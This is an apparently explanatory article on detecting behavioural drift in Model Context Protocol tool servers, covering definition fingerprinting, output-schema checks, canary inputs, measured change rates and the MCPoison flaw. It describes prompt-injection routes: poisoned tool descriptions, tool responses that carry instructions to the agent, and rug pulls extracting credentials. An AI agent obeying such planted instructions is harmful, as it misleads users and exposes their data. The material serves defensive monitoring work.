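# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed tool servers with canary inputs, output-schema checks and cross-context comparison

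## Tool servers and the ways their behaviour changes

A tool server is a program that offers functions, called tools, to an AI agent and returns their results. An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act. The model itself only produces text, so it uses tools to search files, query a database, send an email or convert currency. A third party often writes and runs these tools. Most agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the protocol's public registry in August 2026.

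An organisation may review a tool server before approving it and connecting it to its agents, but the review covers only the server as it was at that time. Behavioural drift is a change in what a tool does or returns for the same input, whether accidental, routine or malicious. It can begin at any time after approval, without any change to the tool's name or description. Methods for detecting drift rely mostly on what the server sends back.

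### One exchange

Suppose a currency tool, `convert(amount, from, to, date)`, returns 95 euros for 100 US dollars at the rate of 3 March 2025. Today's exchange rate changes throughout the day, but the rate for a past date is fixed, so the same call should return the same amount in autumn as it did in spring.

A tool call involves a host, a client and a server. In the Model Context Protocol documentation (2026), the host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. The host creates one client for each server to manage the connection. A server can run locally on the user's machine or remotely on the operator's machines, where it typically serves many clients.

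The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition for each tool, containing its name, a plain-language description, an input schema that specifies the arguments and, optionally, an output schema that specifies the fields and types of the result. For the currency tool, the output schema might specify a number called `amount` and a text field called `currency`. The host combines the definitions from all its servers and passes them to the model.

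The user asks what a 100-dollar deposit was worth in euros on 3 March. The model reads the definitions, picks `convert` and writes the arguments. The client sends them in a second request, `tools/call`. The server runs its code and returns a response, usually text, with structured data if the tool has an output schema. The host adds that response to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything further, and the model answers that the deposit was worth 95 euros.

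Drift does harm because of that last step. The model usually has no second source for the figure, so if `convert` returns 93, the user is given 93. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, point out that hosts commonly insert tool output into the context with no filtering or validation, so a response can carry instructions as well as wrong facts. In one of their examples, a flight-booking tool books the flight correctly and then returns an instruction for the agent to book a particular hotel too.

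The agent's own performance may also not reveal the change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 16 benchmark tasks and replaced some of its tools with altered copies. Wrong values reached 15 of the tasks, but the benchmark scored all 16 as successes.

### What the client can and cannot see

Zhao and colleagues divide a tool into its metadata, its internal logic and its return value, and note that in common implementations neither the host nor the model can inspect the logic. The client receives the tool's definition and response, but has no view of the code, the libraries it depends on, or the side effects, which are anything the tool does besides returning a response, such as sending data somewhere or writing a file. A determined user can read a local server's package or watch its network traffic, but can do neither with a remote server.

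The protocol lets server authors declare side effects. A tool definition may carry annotations, which are flags such as `readOnlyHint`, used to mark a tool that modifies nothing. The flags are not binding, and Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges in a blog post on annotations that a server can present itself as read-only and still delete the user's files. When the flags were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it had no reason to trust. In response, the standard defined every annotation as a hint and required clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers.

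Servers can also notify clients when their list of tools changes. Clients have to subscribe to these notices, and delivery is best effort, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The notices cover only the tool list, so the protocol has no message to tell clients that an operator has rewritten the code behind `convert` without changing its definition.

### Definition, response and side effects

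Three things about a tool can change, then, and each can change without the others.

Suppose someone edits the description of `convert` to instruct the model to include the user's bank account number with every request. The definition has changed, but the tool still converts 100 dollars to 95 euros. Anyone who kept a copy of the old definition can detect the change by comparing it with the new one.

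If instead the definition stays identical but the tool starts returning 93, comparing definitions won't reveal the change. Only someone who knows what the tool used to return will notice it.

The hardest case to detect is a tool that still returns 95 but also sends each amount to an outside party. Its definition and output, the two visible parts, are unchanged. Chen and colleagues compare a tool's responses with recorded ones, and they acknowledge that a tool would pass their check if it leaked a user's message history without changing its responses.

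A server can be faulty even if its behaviour has never changed, because its answers may differ between contexts. A context is the set of circumstances of a call that may affect the answer: region, account, client, network and time. For example, a server might have returned 95 to callers in Germany and 93 to callers in Brazil since its first day. Someone who repeats the same call from Berlin every night will see 95 each time and correctly conclude that nothing has changed over time, but won't detect the difference between regions. Time is part of the context because a tool may answer differently at night or under heavy load and be back to normal by morning.

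A server's operator can use information about each request to treat callers differently. Each request normally carries the client's name and version, and a remote server also receives the caller's network address and any credentials. Much of this variation is legitimate. For example, the standard lets the list of tools depend on the caller's permissions. But it means that a reviewer's test account and a paying customer's account can get different answers from what looks like the same tool.

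### Where the changes come from

The simplest cause of a behaviour change is a new release. For example, the maintainer of `convert` decides that money should have two decimal places, so the tool returns the text "95.00" instead of the number 95. This may break a program that adds up the results, even though a person reading the answer sees no difference. With local servers, new releases can arrive without anybody deciding to install them. Zhao and colleagues describe configuration settings that make the host fetch the latest package at every launch, so a user may be running different code from the code they inspected the day before.

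Users can pin a server by telling the installer to fetch one exact version, but the server's behaviour can still change if its dependencies do. Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same requests to a set of published servers over eleven weeks, and some tools began to answer differently after a reinstall at the same version number. The development kit behind those servers accepts any release of a validation library across two major versions. The reinstall picked a different release from that range, which changed the form of the error messages. A currency tool affected in this way would still convert 100 dollars to 95 euros, but its error message for a nonexistent currency would be worded differently.

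Many tools only pass on data that others maintain. In the same study, the output of weather tools drifted because the weather changed. The drift was harder to explain in a tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. On a scale from 0 (agreement with the recorded responses) to 1 (complete disagreement), its score was 0.10 after a day and reached 1.00 by day 55, although its version number stayed the same and the scores of two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues trace the drift to the documentation service that the tool queries, but they could not identify what had changed there. Fixing the date prevents most drift of this kind in `convert`, but not all of it. The supplier of exchange rates may correct an old figure, or the operator may switch from a central bank's reference rate to a commercial supplier's closing rate, and 95 becomes 95.20, though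 neither number is wrong.

Operators of large services usually send a small share of traffic to a new version first and widen the share if nothing breaks. During such a staged rollout both versions are live, and two identical calls a second apart can return 95 and 95.20. The latest revision of MCP makes a client more likely to see both versions. Under the previous revision, a remote server could issue a session identifier that tied the client to a single running copy of the server. Since July 2026, any request can land on any copy, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If 5% of requests go to the new version at random, a single test call has a 5% chance of reaching it, and twenty calls have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of reaching it at least once.

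The address behind a name can change too. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping their registry name, a change that clients already connected cannot see through the protocol. Either a change of hosting company or a takeover would produce this pattern. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, outlines a case in which a trusted server's domain registration lapses and an attacker buys the domain, so that every existing client then connects to the attacker. To pass for `convert`, the attacker would only need to copy its definition and look up the rates.

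Occasionally a tool's output changes because of something on the user's side, even though the server is unchanged. One file tool in the eleven-week study began to list an extra directory because someone had renamed a folder on the machine doing the measuring.

Finally, the operator may be compromised or dishonest. In another scenario from Shen and colleagues, a calculator server passes review, and six months later an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and rewrites the tool's description to extract cloud credentials. In a third scenario, the maintainer adds usage reporting that collects customers' access keys. An operator who also handled customers' payments could have `convert` quote 93 and keep the difference.

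### Rug pulls

A rug pull is a deliberate harmful change to a tool after users have approved it. The catalogue by Shen and colleagues lists it as entry MCP-16, "Rug Pull / Dynamic Behavior Change", in which a server starts out useful and trustworthy and later replaces its descriptions, modifies its implementation or reroutes its endpoint. The entry also covers malicious updates to a server's dependencies, where the operator may be as much a victim as the users, and gradual change in steps that are each too small to raise an alarm.

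Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and tool servers and inspects the traffic, uses "rug pull" more narrowly, for a silent change in a tool's description or schema. A client that stores a fingerprint of each approved definition will catch any such change, but it will miss a `convert` that starts returning 93 under its old definition. MCP-16 includes that case, so its wider meaning is more useful for monitoring behaviour.

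No definition provides a way to infer intent from a response. A tool may return 93 because an exchange rate was corrected or because of fraud, and the response is identical in both cases. *MCPShield* (2026) proposes a defence in which a language model rates a server's drift from 1 to 5. The model is instructed not to treat change alone as malicious, and to give high scores only when the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. The Model Context Protocol community has not yet settled how to treat such changes. The charter of the protocol's Security Interest Group puts "runtime drift and post-admission change" on the group's agenda, including whether a change after approval is a versioning matter, a reason to seek approval again or a security event.

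### Four uses of the word "canary"

Miners once took canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. In computing, "canary" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

A canary input is a chosen tool call, or a prompt if a language model answers, sent only to check whether the response has changed. One example is a nightly call to `convert` for 100 dollars at the exchange rate of 3 March 2025.

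A canary deployment is the first stage of a staged rollout. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The operator runs it on real traffic to decide whether a new version is fit to release. The rest of the service still runs the old version, which gives the operator a concurrent control group. An outside user who sends canary inputs can usually compare the results only with earlier ones. Google calls before-and-after comparison risky even for operators, because other things may have changed in the meantime, making it harder to attribute a difference to the new version.

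A canary token is a planted object that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Canarytokens' *Getting Started* describes a typical token as a unique web address or hostname that triggers an email to its owner when somebody visits it. Grafana Labs, a software company, planted fake cloud access keys among its real secrets. When an attacker stole the secrets and ran a scanner to see which keys worked, the scanner's check of the fake keys set off the alarm. Tokens reveal leaks that a server's reply to a canary input may not show.

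A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of an AI benchmark put in their test files. Developers can search for it to keep those files out of training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the test files.

### The comparisons available

A client can detect drift only by comparing a tool's responses with some reference. Schema checks compare a response with the tool's declaration, and canary inputs allow comparison with responses recorded when the server was trusted. Cross-context comparison sends the same input from several regions, accounts or clients and compares the answers with one another. Methods that learn from live calls compare each response with recent traffic.

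## How often deployed tool servers change

The measured rate of change depends on which part of the server is compared. Researchers have separately measured changes in the registry entry, the list of tools, the packages installed on the user's machine and the responses to repeated calls. These rates cannot be combined into one figure because each study covered a different population of servers over a different length of time.

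### What servers advertise

The largest count of changes covers registry entries. The public registry keeps every version a developer publishes, so Kraishan could compare consecutive versions without contacting any servers. The August 2026 snapshot held 72,606 version records going back to September 2025. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version, which gave 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions. For each pair, Kraishan compared the server's description, software packages and remote endpoint addresses.

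Just over half of the 8,900 servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of the three. About 21% had added something, such as a second package, and 15.7% had withdrawn a package or an endpoint. The most common change, at 40.6%, was what Kraishan calls a silent change, in which every identifier stays the same but the meaning or destination behind it changes.

"Silent" changes include a good deal of harmless editing, though, because any rewritten description counts. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten theirs. The comparison also excludes the other 12,743 servers, which had published only one version. Across the whole registry, the share that changed is 21%. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that 11.9% of all entries change within 30 days.

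Among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication, and three quarters had changed within a week. Kraishan concludes that an install-time review typically describes a server that had already changed the same day, but this holds only for the servers that changed. The most likely explanation for these early changes is that developers publish, spot a mistake and publish again.

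In the registry, 370 servers moved their endpoint to a different host, which is the closest thing there to a visible rug pull. Kraishan thinks most of these moves are routine migrations and does not call them malicious. The registry does not record who controls a new address or what the server there returns, and Kraishan did not contact the endpoints to find out.

The registry contains even less information about tools. Its format has no field for tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 records contains one. A developer could therefore rewrite the description and code of every tool on a server without changing the server's registry entry.

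Kraishan therefore also fetched source code for 14,353 servers and scanned it for weaknesses, including tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. The scan found no cases, which would statistically put the rate below about one server in 3,700. The true upper bound is higher because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories and had no descriptions to check in the rest. It also looked for fixed patterns of wording, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and would miss disguised versions. The result supports the conclusion that crude poisoning of the kind seen in published demonstrations is rare in the registry, but it is not evidence about tools that return wrong values.

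Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code, most often a network service open to anyone without a login. This correlation may help with choosing which servers to watch. Kraishan thinks the silent changes and the weaknesses both come from immature development practices, and the data cannot show that either causes the other.

### Tool lists and availability

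In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the tool definitions that the registry leaves out. They used npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, where old versions usually stay available for download. From 1,461 packages they kept the 515 servers that still ran, which had 9,273 versions in total. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, leaving fewer than half unchanged.

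These servers averaged 18 versions each, compared with between three and four in the official registry. Excluding packages that no longer ran probably skewed the sample towards better-maintained ones. The 54.6% is also a lifetime total, not a figure for a fixed period. Still, it gives a sense of the workload for a client that stores a fingerprint of every approved definition. On an actively developed server, roughly a third of the original tools will eventually stop matching their fingerprints because somebody improved them. The most common change in the npm packages was new wording in a tool's description, followed by the addition of a new tool.

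Legitimate changes to a server can still make the agents that use it perform worse. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 123 servers with the kinds of changes they had observed, then gave agents the same tasks on the old and new versions. Task scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect.

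Remote servers also stop working. The same team tested 1,869 endpoints on Smithery, a hosting platform for MCP servers, once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The team attributes the decline to failed deployments after incompatible updates, because the most common failures were "bad request" and "internal server error" replies. A "bad request" reply means the server rejected the form of the request, so an outdated test client could also cause it.

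*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports much faster turnover. Padilla collected addresses from eleven public sources, including certificate logs, code-hosting sites and internet-wide scanners, and tried the opening MCP handshake with each. On 21 July 2026, 464 addresses answered as MCP servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer did. Padilla suggests that many were temporary: previews of unfinished web applications, automated test runs, demonstration pages that restart, and developers' laptops that had gone offline.

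That figure rests on one pair of scans, and the scanning may account for part of it. In the three days before 21 July, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, although the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%. The study counted a server as gone if a single scan missed it. It also covers only servers reachable over the internet, so it leaves out those that run on a user's own machine.

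An organisation that reviews servers before approving them will mostly pick the kind found in a hosting catalogue, so the Smithery decline is probably the better guide to what it will face. Even at that rate, a monitor will often get no response. It should record failed calls separately from changed responses and repeat its full set of comparisons when a server comes back, since the code or the owner may be new.

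### The code beneath a fixed version

An organisation can avoid these releases by naming one exact version in its configuration, but the server's dependencies may still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes one such server in the lab of Corelight, a network-security company. James Lagermann, a director there, found that the server had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, though nobody had touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

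The cause was uvx, a launcher that downloads and runs Python packages, which the coding assistants on that workstation used to start their servers. The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which lists an exact version and a cryptographic hash for every dependency, but uvx didn't use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the environment, it chose versions of the server's 60 or so dependencies again from the public Python index, based on the package's declared requirements. Most launches reused a stored build, but the store still held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

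This was one server on one workstation, but the conditions for it are common. Of the 35 servers Corelight reviewed from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, 23 had recommended installation steps that fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. The measurement covers only packages; nobody compared the server's answers under the 15 sets, and they may all have been the same. The risk is that an attacker hijacks one of those packages. A hijacked release may be public for only minutes or hours, but each rebuild is another chance to install it. The servers on Corelight's workstation could reach the firewall and ten other management systems.

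Lagermann's team also tested a remedy. They installed five servers once from a lock file, launched them directly and switched off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the package lists never changed. However, servers frozen this way miss updates. On one, 40 packages were older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security.

### Responses to repeated inputs

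Of these studies, only the eleven-week census by Chen and colleagues measured whether tools gave the same answers over time. The team picked 18 published servers, seven from the protocol's official reference collection and eleven from the community. They favoured reputable publishers and high download counts, and called only read-only tools. Two servers would not start without access keys. The other 16 offered 59 tools for jobs such as reading files, querying databases, searching the web and reporting the weather.

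Each server ran at an exact version. The team called every tool with generated inputs, recorded the responses, and then sent the same inputs again eleven times, between one and 77 days later.

On the first day they ran every input three times to measure how much an unchanged tool's responses to the same input differ from one another, which this section calls self-distance. After harmless variation such as timestamps was removed, 35 tools gave the same response each time and 16 did not. The remaining eight were on two servers that returned only errors. A tool counted as drifting only if its later responses differed from the recorded ones by more than its self-distance. After one day, 12 tools' responses had changed, but only four had changed by more than their self-distance, and another two had changed because of faults in the test set-up.

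By the end of the study seven tools had drifted. A score of 1 means complete disagreement with the recorded responses.

| Tool | After 1 day | Days 22 to 77 | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weather | 1.00 | 1.00 | New weather |
| Weather forecast | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.71 | New weather |
| Air quality | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.29 | New readings |
| Documentation recommender | 0.10 | 0.54, rising to 1.00 by day 55 | The documentation service it queries |
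| First file tool | No drift | 1.00 | Validation library |
| Second file tool | No drift | 1.00 | Validation library |
| Reference-server tool | No drift | 0.80 | Validation library |

The three weather tools were working properly. A weather tool that repeated its answer from eleven weeks earlier would be broken.

The documentation recommender is harder to judge. Better recommendations, a reorganised website or a fault at the documentation service could each explain its climb.

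The last three tools' error messages changed form after a reinstall at the same version. The team had to reinstall four servers between the first and second replays, and nobody had recorded which release of the validation library had been installed before. This is the mechanism Corelight found, but in JavaScript packages instead of Python ones, and here the effect on responses is visible.

Seven of 59 is about 12%, but the seven tools are on only four servers, so the percentage reflects only a few separate events. Ten of the 35 steady tools answered every input with an error, which is weak evidence that their normal answers are steady. The sample also leans towards well-known publishers, whereas the median server in Kraishan's census has one GitHub star. The versions were fixed, so the count excludes changes from ordinary new releases. All 16 servers also ran on the team's own machine, so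 no remote operator could replace their code. The rate is probably higher for an organisation that accepts updates and uses remote servers.

### What the rates mean for a monitor

Most of the differences that a monitor finds will be benign. Chen and colleagues saw no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases, but their sample is too small to show that attacks are rare. If one tool in twenty turned malicious, a random sample of 59 would still contain no malicious tools about 5% of the time. At the rate in the census, a monitor that watches 1,000 tools and raises an alarm at any change beyond self-distance would flag about 119 of them in eleven weeks for ordinary reasons. If one more tool turned malicious and the monitor caught it, that alarm would be one among about 120.

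Better inputs, such as a conversion at a past date's exchange rate, can prevent some of the background alarms. The remaining alarms are quicker to sort if each one includes the old and new responses side by side, because a person can easily tell a reworded error message from a changed sum of money, even if the two get similar scores.

Pinning versions, even with a lock file, does not keep a tool's behaviour constant, because the services it queries and any code running on somebody else's machine can still change. Pins are still worth using alongside a monitor because they narrow the search for a cause when a response changes. If the packages are known to be identical, the cause must lie in the data, the configuration or the environment.

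The validation-library changes all appeared at the reinstall and stayed the same afterwards, so a replay right after every installation would catch changes of that kind immediately. The four tools that depended on outside services had all drifted within a day, and their scores later held steady, fluctuated or rose, so tracking them would require regular replays.

### What remains unmeasured

None of these studies reports sending the same call from two regions or two accounts, so there is no estimate of how often tool servers treat callers differently. In the survey with the widest reach, *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) called 355,460 tools on 88,913 servers in November 2026 to find out which ones put paid advertisements in their results. They made the calls from one vantage point and on few dates.

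They tested short-term stability by sending the same queries to 171 tools that returned advertisements, in five rounds 15 minutes apart. The sets of advertisements were nearly the same, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. This shows stability over about an hour for one caller, but a tool could pass the test and still show different advertisements to callers in Brazil and Germany.

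Differences between accounts are even harder to study from outside. Pouryousef and colleagues found 159,724 endpoints that required credentials and 101,363 that were open to them. The closed endpoints probably include paid and corporate services, and only customers of those services can compare what different accounts receive.

There is also no figure for how often operators of remote servers change a tool's code while leaving its definition unchanged. Liu and colleagues tracked whether remote servers worked and how their tool definitions changed, but did not compare returned values over time. None of these counts include side effects.

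## Checking a server against its declared definitions and output schema

The tool definition is the easiest part of a server to check, because a client can request it without running any tool. MCP gives clients no way to verify that a tool is still the one the user approved, and Shen and colleagues list this gap as a separate threat, MCP-27. Kraishan found that the public registry holds no tool definitions, so clients have to keep their own record of them.

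### Fingerprinting a definition

The usual record is a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the definition. *MCP Drift Detection*, from the documentation of ai-tool-guard, a library that guards agents' tool calls, describes the procedure. The library takes a tool's name and schema, sorts the keys of every object, writes the result as one string and calculates the string's SHA-256 hash. It stores the hash when the user approves the tool. Whenever the client lists the server's tools again, the library can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the stored ones. It flags any tool whose hash has changed or that has no stored hash.

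The library sorts keys before hashing because their order in a JSON object has no meaning. Without sorting, the hash would change if a server sent `description` before `inputSchema` one day and after it the next. The library doesn't sort lists, so reordering a tool's required arguments will still trigger an alarm.

Even a tiny change to the text produces an unrelated hash. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb307d7, but changing "dog" to "cog" gives a hash that begins with e4c4d8f3bf76. If the developer of `convert` changes "at the reference rate" to "at the closing rate" in the tool's description, the hash of the full definition will change as much as if the developer had added a page of hidden instructions. The client should therefore store the full definition too, so that a reviewer can compare the two versions.

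ai-tool-guard fingerprints a tool by hashing its name and schema. A tool's main description sits outside its schema, so the hash would miss the new wording in `convert`. A safer fingerprint includes every field of the definition: name, title, description, both schemas and annotations.

Security engineers call this approach trust on first use. The client records what it first receives and raises an alarm if that changes. The security company Trail of Bits built this approach into mcp-context-protector, a wrapper for MCP applications. According to the company's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), the wrapper pins tool descriptions and the server's instructions, which are general guidance for the model. Trust on first use does not protect against a definition that was malicious from the start, so somebody still has to read the definitions before approving them.

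*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign their definitions and give each one a version number. A valid signature shows that the definition came from the provider and that nobody has altered it since, which a hash stored by the client cannot show. The signed definition can also include a hash of the technical contract for the service behind the tool. A change to that contract would require a new version and a new approval, even if the description stayed the same. But the contract covers only the form of requests and responses, so `convert` could start returning 93 without the contract changing. A dishonest provider could also sign a false definition with its own valid key.

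### MCPoison

A flaw in the code editor Cursor shows the danger of tying approval to a name instead of to content. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) calls the flaw MCPoison. Cursor reads a configuration file in each project that lists the name, command and arguments for each MCP server to start. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared, but afterwards checked only the name.

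An attacker with write access to a shared project could add an entry with a harmless command, such as `echo`, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with one that gave the attacker remote control of the colleague's machine. Cursor would run the new command without asking, and run it again each time the colleague opened the project. The three researchers, at the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. Cursor released a fix on 29 July and now asks for approval again after any edit to an entry, even an added space.

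Fingerprinting tool definitions would not have stopped the MCPoison swap, because the malicious command runs before the client lists any tools. Herkos, a scanner that compares tool descriptions with a saved copy, misses the swap because it never reads the command or its arguments, as Herkos' own *Rug-pull after approval* states. A client should therefore also fingerprint the launch configuration and compare it before starting the server. Even then, an unchanged command may install different dependencies, as it did in Corelight's lab.

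### Different behaviour under the same definition

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, ran pairs of real releases whose relevant definitions were identical. One pair came from the protocol's reference server for Git. Given the same call, the November 2025 release treated an argument as a command-line option and created a file, while the December release rejected the call. The other pair came from DBHub, a database server. Version 0.22.2 changed the database even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refused to. Both changes were security fixes, but a fingerprint of the definitions would have missed them, and it would also miss a change that made a server less secure.

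A matching fingerprint may also come from a different copy of the server than the one that runs the call. If an agent creates a repository through GitHub's MCP server without the `private` argument, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. The two definitions differ, so their fingerprints would too, but the client compares fingerprints when it lists the tools, before it makes the call. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a load balancer that distributed requests at random. Every call that relied on the 1.4 definition but reached a 1.3 copy requested a public repository. Including `private: true` in the call prevented this.

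### Cached tool lists

Comparing fingerprints at every listing works only if the list is current. Since July 2026, servers have had to include two caching fields with each tool list, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. `ttlMs` is how long, in milliseconds, a client may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` determines whether different users may share a stored copy. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives an example in which a `ttlMs` of 300,000 lets the client reuse the list for five minutes. The value is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before the time runs out. A client that receives a change notice discards its stored copy at once.

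The protocol's official Python client caches lists by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, it keeps them for at most 24 hours, even if the server sets a longer time. Suppose a monitor uses this client to list a server's tools once an hour. If the cache time is five minutes, the stored list expires before the next check and the monitor gets a current one. If it is 24 hours, the monitor could keep comparing the old list for up to a day after the server changes it.

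This delay does less harm if the agent uses the same cache, because its model also still receives the approved description. If the agent has its own cache, it may fetch a poisoned description many hours before the monitor does. It is therefore best to compare fingerprints in the client that supplies tool descriptions to the model. A separate monitor should request a new list each time, which it can do in the Python client by setting `cache_mode` to "refresh".

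That setting skips only the client's own cache. If the server marks a list as "public", a gateway shared by many users may return a copy it fetched for another user. That copy doesn't show which list the server would send to the monitor's account.

### Validating a response

An output schema makes it possible to check the response as well as the definition. Output schemas use JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the structure of data. A small one for `convert` might look like this:

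```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount": { "type": "number" },
    "currency": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["amount", "currency"]
}
```

The first line inside the braces requires the result to be an object, which is a set of named fields. `properties` gives the type of each field, and `required` lists the fields that must be present.

A correct response would be `{"amount": 95, "currency": "EUR"}`. The validator confirms that this is an object with both required fields, that 95 is a number and that "EUR" is a string, so the response passes.

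Suppose a new release returns `{"amount": "95.00"}`. This is still an object, but it lacks the required `currency` field, and the quotation marks make `amount` a string where the schema requires a number. The client can reject the response before the model reads it.

### What the protocol requires

Output schemas are still optional in the Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026. If a tool has one, the *Tools* specification requires the server to return structured results that conform to it. Clients "should" validate those results, so a client that doesn't still complies. The protocol also advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model.

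The same revision allowed more kinds of schema. Previously an output schema had to describe an object and could use only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level. A weather tool that returned a list of hourly forecasts had to wrap the list in an object. Now a schema may use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, and a result may be any JSON value, including a list or a single number.

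The wider vocabulary lets a schema refer to another document by its web address. The accepted proposal for the change forbids Model Context Protocol clients from fetching such documents automatically, because a malicious server could use the references to make a client request pages on the client's internal network. The ban also protects fingerprints, because a server's operator could rewrite any part of a schema stored at a web address without changing the definition or its hash. The proposal also recommends limiting a schema's depth or validation time, since a server could send one that takes an enormous amount of computation to process.

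### Why responses pass too easily

Most tools have no output schema. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub, and only 234 (12.6%) included an output schema. *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey* covers the code of 22 popular servers. Eighteen returned only text, and three returned both text and structured data. The last, from the database company Supabase, defined output schemas in its code but removed them before sending its tool list. The servers in this survey were chosen to illustrate different approaches, so its proportions are rough, but both counts suggest that schema checks can cover only a small minority of tools.

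It is unknown how often tools return output that matches their declared schema. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 servers drawn at random from the registry. Of these, 195 started, and they offered 2,766 tools. None of the tool definitions had a fatal schema error, but Afsar did not test what the tools returned.

Bug reports confirm that mismatches happen. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) classifies 833 faults from 473 projects, of which 147 concerned data and schemas. In one, a response lacked required fields and contained a badly formatted date. The study also found servers that reported success when the tool had behaved incorrectly. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a developer describes a tool in Apple's programming software that declares an output schema but returns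 no structured data.

When a server is built on the protocol's Python development kit, a schema mismatch may reach the client as an ordinary error. According to Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, this kit validates each result before sending it. In one example there, an outside weather service stops supplying humidity, and the client receives an error message instead of the incomplete data. A monitor that counted only schema violations would miss this failure, so it should also track error rates.

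Error messages can also escape validation. The specification's example of a tool error contains only text, which leaves the client with no structured data to check. Clients should still pass such errors to the model so it can correct its call, but an attacker could use them to give the model instructions.

Many schemas are also too loose to be useful. The Python kit derives a schema from a function's return type. If a function returns text, the schema requires one text field called `result`, and any text satisfies it. If the developer specifies only a generic dictionary, the schema accepts any object.

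More detailed schemas also have gaps. JSON Schema allows extra fields by default, so `convert` could add a field called `note` that contains instructions to the model, and the response would still pass. Setting `additionalProperties` to false prevents this. Many validators also ignore the `format` keyword unless a developer turns it on, so a field that should contain a date may accept "last Tuesday".

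Finally, the schema applies only to the structured data, but many models receive the text. *MCP tool results · field-visibility survey* covers 18 clients. Ten passed only the text to the model, four preferred the structured data, and four passed on both. If `convert` returned 95 in the structured data and 93 in the text, the response would pass validation, but 14 of the 18 clients would give the model the 93.

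### A wrong value that fits the schema

Suppose `convert` starts returning `{"amount": 0.95, "currency": "EUR"}` for 100 dollars, perhaps because a developer mistakenly returned the exchange rate instead of the converted sum. The response passes the schema check because both fields are present and 0.95 is a number. The agent then tells the user that a 100-dollar deposit was worth 0.95 euros.

Differences of scale like this one appear even in MCP's own documentation. The sample weather tool in the specification returns a humidity of 65, meaning 65%, while the sample in the Python kit's documentation returns 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both schemas give the field's type as "number" and state the scale in its description, which validators ignore.

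A range is the simplest additional check. If humidity should be between 0 and 1, a maximum of 1 will catch a switch to percentages in almost all weather. A range of 0 to 100 would miss a switch from percentages to fractions, because 0.83 is also a valid percentage.

For `convert`, the client should divide the result by the amount it sent, because a fixed range on `amount` would have to allow 0.95 euros, the right answer for one dollar. For dollars to euros, any ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is plausible. Here the client sent 100 dollars and got back 0.95 euros, so the ratio is 0.0095, which is far too low.

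A relation between fields gives a tighter check. If the tool also returns the exchange rate it used, the result should equal the amount sent multiplied by that rate, so 100 dollars at 0.95 should give 95 euros. The check has to allow for rounding, and the allowance must grow with the amount. A rate rounded to four decimal places can be off by 0.00005, an error of half a cent on 100 dollars but 50 euros on a million. JSON Schema cannot express multiplication, so the client needs a few lines of code to run this check.

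If the tool's output doesn't include the exchange rate, the client can compare two calls, since 200 dollars should give twice as many euros as 100. This detects a tool that returns the rate instead of the converted amount, because it gives 0.95 both times, but not one that divides every result by 100, because its results still double.

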